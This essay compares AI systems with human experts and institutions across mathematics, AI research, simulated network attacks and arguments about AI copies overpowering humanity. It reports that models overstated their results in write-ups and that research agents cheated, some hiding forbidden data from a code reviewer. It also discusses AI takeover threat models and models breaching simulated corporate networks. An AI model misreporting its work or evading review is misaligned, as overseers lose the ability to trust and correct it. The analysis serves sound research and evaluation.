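Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Some mathematicians had suspected that AI would succeed mainly by finding these, since a computer can search many cases for one that breaks a conjecture. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

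The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of AI surpassing a field's record. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed this conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Many of the world's best mathematicians tried and failed to settle it over the next 167 years, so it is hard to argue that they had overlooked it or lacked a reason to try. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's Claude models, and a computer has checked every step.

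Alpöge guided the work, and the models were not available to the public. A mathematician, an AI and a company's computers produced the proof together, so we can't tell whether the AI would have succeeded alone. But it is reasonable to credit most of the difference to AI, because other mathematicians had worked on the problem for generations without such a model.

### Whose ideas were in the proofs?

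AI surpassed mathematicians' published work by drawing on it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, along with two papers that had used the technique. It replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer was stunned and thought the solutions "deeply creative".

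The comparison is fair despite this borrowing, because human mathematicians also build on each other's papers and could all have read Sauer's. But AI has not reproduced the institution of mathematics, because it started from centuries of definitions, theorems and failed attempts that people had already written down.

Mathematics also involves deciding which questions matter and understanding the answers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. Reading and absorbing the papers could take them years. AI models might also do this work, but counts of solved problems can't measure how well they do it.

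The dispute over OpenAI's release was partly about who sets the field's aims. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson reports that many people mocked this sentence and that the group speaks only for its members. Mathematicians had in one sense asked for the work, since they posed the problems, but they did not choose to have one company answer hundreds of them in a day.

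### A method that people did find

A test made up of open problems favors AI, because open problems are ones that nobody has solved, so AI cannot score below people. Humanity's Last Exam had the opposite bias, because it left out questions that models could answer. A fairer test of AI against a field's record would include problems that people have solved, with the solutions hidden from the AI.

Epoch AI ran a test of this kind in October. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI models to invent a method for training other models that would work as well as one from a recent paper. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models tested had never seen the paper that introduced it.

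GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over the usual training method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. If the usual method scored 50 on a test and the human method scored 60, 15% of the gain would mean a score of 51.5. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models came closer but still did not equal the human method, even though they already had information about it.

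This human reference is also harder to match than it looks. Researchers try many ideas and publish the few that work, and Epoch AI picked one of those published successes. Many human research teams given the same task would probably have fallen short as well. A better comparison would give several teams the same problem, budget and deadline as the AI. One method is also too small a sample to support a general conclusion about research.

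AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and yet fail to improve a training method. One likely reason is that a model can check a step in a proof almost at once but has to run a slow, expensive experiment to find out whether a training method works. Results in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how well AI does in fields where institutions spend most of their effort on experiments.

An AI that can't replace a research team may still speed one up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research. METR estimates that the company's AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing research and development. The assessment compares an institution using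 AI with the same institution using less of it. It covers much more of the institution's work than Epoch AI's test, but doesn't score the AI separately.

### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over simulated company networks without human help. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the human time for a 32-step corporate attack at 14 hours, so the human reference time is quite uncertain.

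By February 2026, the best attempt reported in that paper had completed 22 of the 32 steps. The later steps take longer, so these 22 made up only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours of work. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, in three of its ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

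Neither result means that AI has beaten a company. The 20 hours are an estimate for one expert attacking alone, so they compare the model with a single attacker, not with the organisation under attack. The simulated company had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

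AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, more closely resembles a real opponent. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has automated protection and no weaknesses planted for models to find, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

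| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The time and cost figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78%, because a model with a lower rate would succeed in all 12 less than 5% of the time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

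GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, and AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. These times are for different jobs, since the model was breaking into the network and AISI was building it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage still treated this as AI doing in five hours what took people five months. A human reference would need expert attackers to attempt the same network, or at least an estimate of how long they would take. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a precise number on the difference.

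A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had planned, though they still had no login details. The test therefore resembled an attack by someone already partly inside the network. AISI plans to use two separate starting points in the next version, one outside the network and one inside it.

In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists other differences from a real company. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, no real users and no human or AI responding to incidents. Its small size could make it harder or easier to attack, since there are fewer ways in but also less to search. But AISI regards the result as a minimum, because larger budgets, better software around the models or a human guide could improve on it.

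The missing security team is probably the most important difference. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and would always succeed if nobody was watching. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing each step and always stopped the attack when they did, 19% of attacks would finish (0.95³²). With a 10% chance per step, 3% would. Real chances vary from step to step, and a careful attacker would try to lower them, but a model that has never faced defenders has not had to do this.

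Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports a test against an AI defender. When the defender changed the network's defences during attacks, the attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time, depending on the setup. Alias Robotics sells security products, so it has an interest in this result, but a large drop is to be expected when the target can respond.

Even if an AI successfully attacked a well-staffed company, that would not show that AI could do the company's work, or even run its security. An attacker needs only one way in, while the defenders have to close all of them and keep the business running. Defence is therefore a conjunctive task in Steiner's sense. To compare AI with a security department, an evaluator could have each defend the same network against the same attackers for several months, and count the break-ins, false alarms and hours of lost business.

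## Can many copies of an expert-level AI replace an institution?

A firm with an AI that works as well as a good engineer can run as many copies as its computers allow, without having to find and hire each additional engineer. If enough copies can do the work of an organisation, an AI only has to reach the single-expert baseline before its owner can match an institution by spending more money.

### The argument from numbers

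Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI of roughly human ability could be enough to overpower humanity, because it could come to rival people in numbers and resources. Other writers had imagined an AI far more intelligent than any person.

The argument relies on the fact that developing a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky supposed that around 2036 someone would train a system able to do more or less any intellectual work that a person can do remotely from a computer. Training would take 10^30 operations, and running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computing that trained the system could then run copies of it for a combined total of:

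10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is 300 million copies running for a year each, or more than 1,000 times the staff of Google. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each computer.

Karnofsky didn't adjust for working hours. A copy running nonstop at human speed works 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a person, so 300 million copies would do the work of 1.3 billion people. But the estimate is only as reliable as the two guesses about computing. If a copy needed 10^15 operations per second, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million.

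Karnofsky assumes in the post that the copies coordinate, but he says little about how, beyond a footnote suggesting that they could email each other.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of one model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could take on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he uses an illustrative population of 50 million.

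Each of these copies would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. That standard is much higher than the single-expert baseline, and higher even than the composite expert behind MMLU's 89.8%, so Amodei's essays don't support the claim that matching one expert is enough. Karnofsky's argument comes closer to supporting it, but it requires a system that can do nearly everything a remote worker does, which no single-expert baseline tests.

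### From computers to workers

A similar calculation for a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5, appears in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). It can be written as three factors:

workers = copies running at once × speed relative to a person × (hours worked per day / 8)

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If each copy writes 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed assumed in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), that is 6.3 million copies running day and night. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. A copy writing 126,000 tokens an hour would work at between one-eighth and 1.3 times human speed, far below Amodei's 10 to 100 times. Since the copies work 24 hours a day instead of eight, together they would do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million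 people.

The answer depends heavily on how one measures a person's work. The table applies four measures to the same computers. The first two count a copy that runs all day as one worker.

| Measure of one person's work | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| A human brain, at 10^15 operations per second | 120,000 |
| Karnofsky's assumption of 10^14 operations per second | 1.2 million |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 2.4–24 million |
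| Eight hours of human thought, at 240,000 tokens | 80 million |

The highest figure is more than 600 times the lowest. Epoch AI combined the last two measures into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer employs 2.1 million people.

The number has probably grown since. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its computing that year to run models. This would raise the 7 million to about 13 million. The figure will be a little over 40 million at the end of 2026 if models need as much computing per task as before and OpenAI's capacity grows as fast as the world's, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 3.4-fold a year. But OpenAI uses these computers to serve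 about a billion people, and would have to stop serving them to put the whole workforce on one project.

Epoch AI also counts workers only on tasks that AI can already do. When the group tested models on its own work, the best ones met 65% of the marking criteria. Running more copies would mostly produce more work that someone has to fix.

### Who directs them?

OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science. People still set the priorities and judged the results. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

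At that rate, supervision would require a large staff. Suppose 7 million digital workers each complete one such task a day, and half of the tasks need five minutes of a person's attention. Supervising them would take about 36,000 people working full-time, while Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have a combined staff of around 10,000. Agents are currently used on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in June 2026, staff at the 99th percentile of use regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to two or three agents running around the clock.

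Models may soon need less human help. Until they do, the number of people who can direct the work limits how many copies are useful, and computing power alone won't produce an organisation.

### Two judges or ten

Millions of copies can do millions of separate jobs, but they add much less when they all judge the same question. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the judgements of any number of copies is worth no more than averaging those of two independent judges. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten independent judges. A hundred copies would already be worth 9.2, so the next few million would add almost nothing.

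These correlations are only illustrations. Copies given the same question differ because of chance and any differences in their instructions, so the true correlation will vary from task to task. Human experts share errors too, since many have read the same textbooks, but an institution can recruit people with different training and experience.

Shared errors also weaken internal checks. If each copy overlooks 10% of the faults in a design and the copies' oversights are independent, two copies would both overlook only 1% of the faults. If their oversights had a correlation of 0.1, both would overlook 1.9%, and at 0.5 both would overlook 5.5%. In the Stockholm screening study, pairing one radiologist with AI helped because the two missed different cancers. Pairing the AI with a second copy of itself would probably have helped less.

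The limit on averaging doesn't apply to tasks where someone can check the answer. If a computer can verify a proof, or tests can show that a program works, one success in a thousand attempts is enough. Many copies then help as long as their attempts differ. But copies can get stuck on the same problems. On MLE-bench, extra attempts by o1-preview helped far less than they would have if the attempts had been independent.

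The limit also doesn't apply when copies divide the work. If each translates a different document, a random mistake by one copy affects only the document it translated, but a misunderstanding they all share would still affect every document.

### Teams that talk their expert down

A team might do better than a simple average if its members recognised who knew most. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with teams of four AI agents that had no leader or assigned roles. The agents first gave their own answers, then discussed the problem for four rounds, and a majority vote decided the team's answer.

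In two of the tasks, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving a disaster. One agent, the expert, had the official reasoning about each item. In the shipwreck task, the team's errors were 56% larger than the expert's when the other agents did not know which agent was the expert, and 59% larger when they did. The result was similar whether the four agents were copies of one model or a mixture of two models.

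Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The pooled score in the table counts the questions that at least one member answered correctly on its own.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who was best on each question | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
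| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

The paper's main finding is that teams fell short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1%. The human reference problem recurs here because the "expert" is whichever model did best on each question. Teams are therefore compared with a pooled score that nobody could have achieved without knowing the answers. The team was well behind the best single model only in mathematics. On four other benchmarks it was only half a point to two points behind, which could be chance with 100 questions each.

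The 41.1% figure also comes from a team that didn't know which member to trust. When Pappu and colleagues told the team, the largest shortfall was 24%, and the team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. This suggests that much of the difficulty with these questions was identifying the right member. In the survival tasks, however, naming the expert did not help.

Pappu and colleagues attribute the losses to compromise. In one task, the expert explained why a heating unit was of little use on the Moon, and another agent proposed ranking it about eighth as a compromise. In two of the three psychology tasks, teams did worse the more their members compromised and better the more they deferred to the expert. Teams of eight also did worse than teams of two or four. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because they are trained to be agreeable, but they did not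 test versions without that training.

One benefit of compromise was that a team lost little accuracy when one member was instructed to sabotage it. The experiments with psychology tasks used small models that are now obsolete, and few companies would let three uninformed employees outvote the one who knew the answer. The results are a good reason to give a team of agents clear roles, but they don't show that a well-organised team would fail.

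### Nine copies on one research problem

Organised copies have done much better on research with a measurable goal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, which are often wrong. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

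Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, sharing findings on a forum and code in a common store. They scored 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Two of the study's researchers had earlier scored 0.23 after seven days on the problem.

The human reference was two researchers tuning four methods from earlier papers. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent at most 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time, and they weren't trying to invent a new method. The agents could also submit results for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to try different random starting points and keep the one that scored best. Even so, the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is too large for luck alone to explain.

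The methods did less well in other tests. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was within the margin of error.

Copies left to choose their own directions soon concentrated on a few ideas. Giving each of the nine copies a different starting direction kept their work varied, and they made faster progress and reached a higher final score. A manager who divides up the work, a role people filled in this study, can therefore reduce the drawbacks of having identical staff.

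### The 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested a more elaborate organisation, set up to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Four agents reviewed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results, while other programs checked their code and scored the trained models.

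For comparison, 28 people submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

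These 28 experts each worked alone and made untested proposals. They could not run an experiment, see the result and try again, which is most of what a researcher does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

Comparing the best of each set also favoured the agents, because each problem had about four human ideas and roughly 150 AI methods. Even if both sets had the same average quality and spread, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. The agents' later methods also built on earlier results, so their advantage came from feedback as well as from the number of methods they tried.

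The comparison looks more reasonable on cost. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though this excludes the cost of the computers that trained and tested the models. A laboratory with a small budget for such problems would have good reason to choose the agents. The result is much weaker evidence that the agents are better researchers than the 28, and it doesn't compare them with a research group.

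A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to an institution's work. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to fix ten problems in the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of those problems. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. One agent had nearly matched the result of Anthropic's training, but only on the ten problems and the audit it had been optimising for. Anthropic's training also has to deal with many other behaviours, including ones that nobody has written a test for.

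### What copies have that staff do not

An advantage of copies is that they all have the same training, so a hundred copies are all as good as the first, while a hundred newly hired engineers vary in ability. In Chen and colleagues' study, the same model could work on any of the ten problems without retraining. The drawback is that the copies use similar methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one technique, and on power-seeking 95% were.

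This sameness did not clearly hurt the results. Chen and colleagues found no relationship between the variety of ideas and the results, and starting the five agents from different human ideas made no difference. But Wen and colleagues had found that assigned directions helped, so the value of variety probably depends on the problem. Variety should matter least where the literature already contains a good approach and the work is mostly refinement.

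Copies can also exchange information quickly. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, the agents' score on flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature review lowered the score more, from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the intact system's score differed by about six points between the two comparisons, so the benefit of the forum could be chance. Human researchers also have forums for written posts, though few could read every colleague's code after each experiment.

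Finally, copies don't resign or retire. But Chen and colleagues' agents began each round of work with no memory of the last one except a file of notes, like a new employee taking over from a predecessor. Unlike new employees, any number of copies can read the same notes at once, but if the notes leave out something important, every copy lacks it. METR's contractors were slower than its maintainers, which suggests that unwritten knowledge can save a lot of time.

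These projects lasted about a week at most, so they can't show whether agents would preserve an organisation's knowledge over several years. Changing the model would also replace every agent on the same day.

Large numbers of agents also create opportunities for misconduct. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent re-ran an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, but some agents tried to hide forbidden training data from the program that reviewed their code. None of the cheating produced a winning method. At the same rate, 7 million workers making one attempt a day would produce about 170,000 cases daily, and the reviewers would also be copies of the same AI.

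### Planes and pilots

Even a well-run workforce of copies would lack most of what an institution owns. Amodei compares this to an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little from more pilots. He lists data, laws and the time cells take to grow among the things that more intelligence can't immediately replace.

Suppose a drug project spends 60% of its time waiting for experiments and patients, and 40% on thinking and writing. If AI copies did the thinking and writing 100 times as fast, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast. To gain more, they would have to reduce the waiting, for example by designing better experiments or running more of them at once, which would require laboratories and permission.

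Amodei thinks many copies of an expert-level AI could replace an institution. He argues that a few major discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, that the same small group of researchers often makes them, and that many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. The CRISPR example is a fair reason to think that some delays come from a shortage of ideas. It is weaker support for a tenfold increase, because connections that look obvious afterwards were once among thousands of unpromising ones, and researchers would have had to test those too.

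Karnofsky argues that copies lacking assets could acquire them by earning money and by recruiting people to rent property and sign contracts. Companies already use skilled labour to acquire buildings and equipment in much the same way. But this takes time and depends on other people's cooperation, so the initial number of copies would be a poor measure of the institution they could become.

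## Which reference does a claim about outmatching institutions need?

People who disagree about whether AI could outmatch institutions often disagree about how strong institutions are, and each side is right about some kinds of work. Some writers think organisations, or civilisation as a whole, can do far more than any single mind, so an AI would have to beat the combined efforts of millions of people. Others think organisations are good at large jobs but surprisingly poor at hard thinking.

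### One project against the rest of the world

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake everyone else. Hanson is an economist, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. They argued mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias and held a live debate in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

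Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that improves its own tools in private until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of success would make UberTool worth investing in, but Hanson asked what could convince anyone that it had that chance. He had the same doubt about AI projects. The rest of the world is already trying to innovate as well as it can, so a small project would have to become better at innovating than everyone else put together.

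How much better depends on where the project starts. If it produces a share s of the world's innovation, and everyone else carries on at the same pace, it matches them once its own output has grown by a factor of:

(1 − s) / s

To match the rest of the world, a project with 1% of the world's innovation would need to become 99 times as productive, while one with 20% would need to become only four times as productive. Hanson's argument is therefore strong against a small secret team and weaker against a company that already does much of the research in its field. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. A doubling would be enough only for a company that had started with a third of the total and whose rivals had not sped up too.

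Yudkowsky accepted that ordinary improvements in tools would not be enough for one project to leave the rest of the world behind. It would need something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. AI's recent results in mathematics support him by suggesting that software can outpace a whole field. But no single project has left the rest of the world behind so far. Several companies produced those results, and when models were tested on Epoch AI's own work, those from two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, shared the lead.

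The rest of the world is the right reference for a claim that one project could take over the world. That reference is far too strong for most claims about outmatching institutions, because an AI could overwhelm a bank or a ministry while being far less capable than the rest of the world.

### Civilisation as the reference

In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the first ARC-AGI puzzles, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly design better and better successors. Yudkowsky quotes and answers the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

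Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. He says that no individual can build an AI more capable than a person, but that civilisation may do it over a long time. In his view, an AI will likewise be one contributor among many, so it won't design a better AI by itself. He adds that if brains were the limit, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't.

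Yudkowsky replies that this relies on the false premise that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has after a great deal of effort. People had studied Go for more than 2,000 years when AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself the game from scratch and surpassed them in three days. If designing AI differs from playing Go in a way that rules this out, Chollet needs to explain the difference.

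One plausible difference is feedback, since a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won each one. This limits Yudkowsky's counterexample to tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, but those have turned out to include some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

Yudkowsky's answer about IQ is more convincing. Einstein's brain was not 100 times the size of other people's, nor did it run 10,000 times as fast. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model. Because people differ so little, the modest power of geniuses is weak evidence about a mind that differed from ours by factors that large. He also asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't rule out humans greatly outperforming chimpanzees.

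The chimpanzee comparison supports the view that human power comes from both our brains and our accumulated knowledge. People with roughly modern brains have existed for about 300,000 years but have farmed for only the last 12,000, which suggests that accumulated knowledge accounts for most of our present power. Chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated very little, so the brain mattered too. Current AI models start with much of humanity's published knowledge because they trained on it. An institution therefore can't count on that knowledge as an advantage over AI, though it still has its private files and the unwritten experience of its staff.

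Yudkowsky also considers what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but their computers did not. He suggests that progress might speed up 50-fold. The usual formula for such cases is:

speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/k)

Here u is the share of the work that stays at its old speed, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. With k at 1,000, a 50-fold speed-up requires u to be only about 2%. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to switch to smaller, quicker experiments, which would reduce the time they spend waiting. They might get u down to 2% in some kinds of AI research, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so in medicine.

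### People with tools

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have tools and organisations, a reference that falls between the lone expert and civilisation. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also by them, explains that human ability comes largely from our mastery of tools, including AI, and is not fixed by biology. Better AI therefore also makes the people in the comparison more capable.

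They also think that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century even though everyone can see the drawbacks. According to a summary quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

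Air traffic control shows how slowly an institution can adopt a technology. This slowness is less reassuring when an institution faces an opponent, because an organisation that takes decades to replace its own equipment may also be slow to respond to an attack.

Letting the human side use AI makes the reference realistic but almost impossible to beat. A team with an AI can always hand in the AI's answer unchanged, so the AI alone can outscore the team only if the people make its answers worse. The claim that people with AI do better than AI alone could remain true even when the people add almost nothing, so it is more useful to report how much they add. Staff who raise the AI's score from 70 to 90 are clearly worth having, but their employer may question their value if they only raise it from 90 to 91.

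In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander and his co-authors expect the most aggressive adopters, especially AI companies, governments and armed forces, to set the pace, however cautious hospitals may be. They also see no reason to treat the best human performance so far as a ceiling. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world.

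On a bell curve, the best of 100 people averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million 4.9 and the best of eight billion 6.4. A larger population could therefore produce someone better than today's champions. But the gains shrink as the population grows, and they don't show how much room for improvement remains in a particular task. Alexander and his co-authors concede that forecasting may not have much room left.

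*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, fairly objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. The critique also treats their prediction about forecasting as false or soon to be false, but the FutureEval results so far support it.

### What are organisations bad at?

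In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways for a mind to be far more capable than a person, which *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It is best at jobs that divide into parts.
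- A quality superintelligence can do thinking that is beyond people in practice, much as people can do thinking that is beyond other animals.

Each kind could eventually build the others, so they differ mainly in what they can do at first. Institutions come closest to the collective kind, though AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group.

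In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligences. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and said that companies and the scientific community do not qualify. Much of this disagreement is about the word, since both definitions allow for a company that is excellent at some tasks, such as building airliners, and bad at others, such as writing novels.

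A more useful question is what kind of advantage a group has. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives several examples. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one can, but they can't make one patient recover ten times as fast. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors.

Yudkowsky builds his case on this difference in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than hire the strongest player it could find. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, similarly says that several fairly good players sharing one army in the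 strategy game StarCraft will lose to a single very good one.

Whether a single fast mind can match an organisation depends heavily on how much of the work can be divided. In the speed-up formula, let u now be the share of a job that one mind has to do in sequence, and k the number of people who share the rest. If u is 10%, 1,000 people finish 9.9 times as fast as one person, so a single mind that thought ten times as fast would keep up with them. If u is 0.1%, they finish 500 times as fast, and the fast mind would be far behind. These figures leave out the time people spend on coordination, which would slow the organisation in both cases.

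Organisations can also be slow to work out a response when something unexpected happens. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but Target as an organisation decided how to respond months or years earlier, when it set its procedures and put someone there to follow them. This works well for shoplifting, but it would work less well against an attacker who tries something new and finishes within a day.

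The usual evidence that groups are weak is a 1999 chess game, Kasparov versus the World. Thousands of volunteers discussed and voted on each move online, guided by four strong players, and lost to Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brains don't combine very efficiently. That is probably true, but such a crowd is not much like an institution.

IBM beat Kasparov in 1997 by building the chess computer Deep Blue. No company could beat the Go champions in 2010, but Google DeepMind did so in 2016 with AlphaGo. An institution with enough time and money can overcome a weakness in its own thinking by building a machine to do that thinking. Yudkowsky uses both games to show that a machine can surpass civilisation, but they also show that an institution can surpass any individual if it is allowed to use the machine.

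Yudkowsky also claims that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and that outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following. These impressions may partly be due to hindsight. If each of 500 employees has an independent 1% chance of finding the best strategy, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them finds it. The company looks foolish afterwards because somebody was right, but it had to choose among 500 opinions without knowing which one was. "Its smartest employee" is then a pooled score, which counts a success if any of the 500 succeeds. It would be fairer to compare the company with one adviser it had picked in advance.

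Yudkowsky has better evidence from the stock market. When a company does something stupid, its share price often drops, which means investors quickly recognised the mistake. Companies could collect such judgements from their own staff through internal prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. Very few do, and he suspects the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

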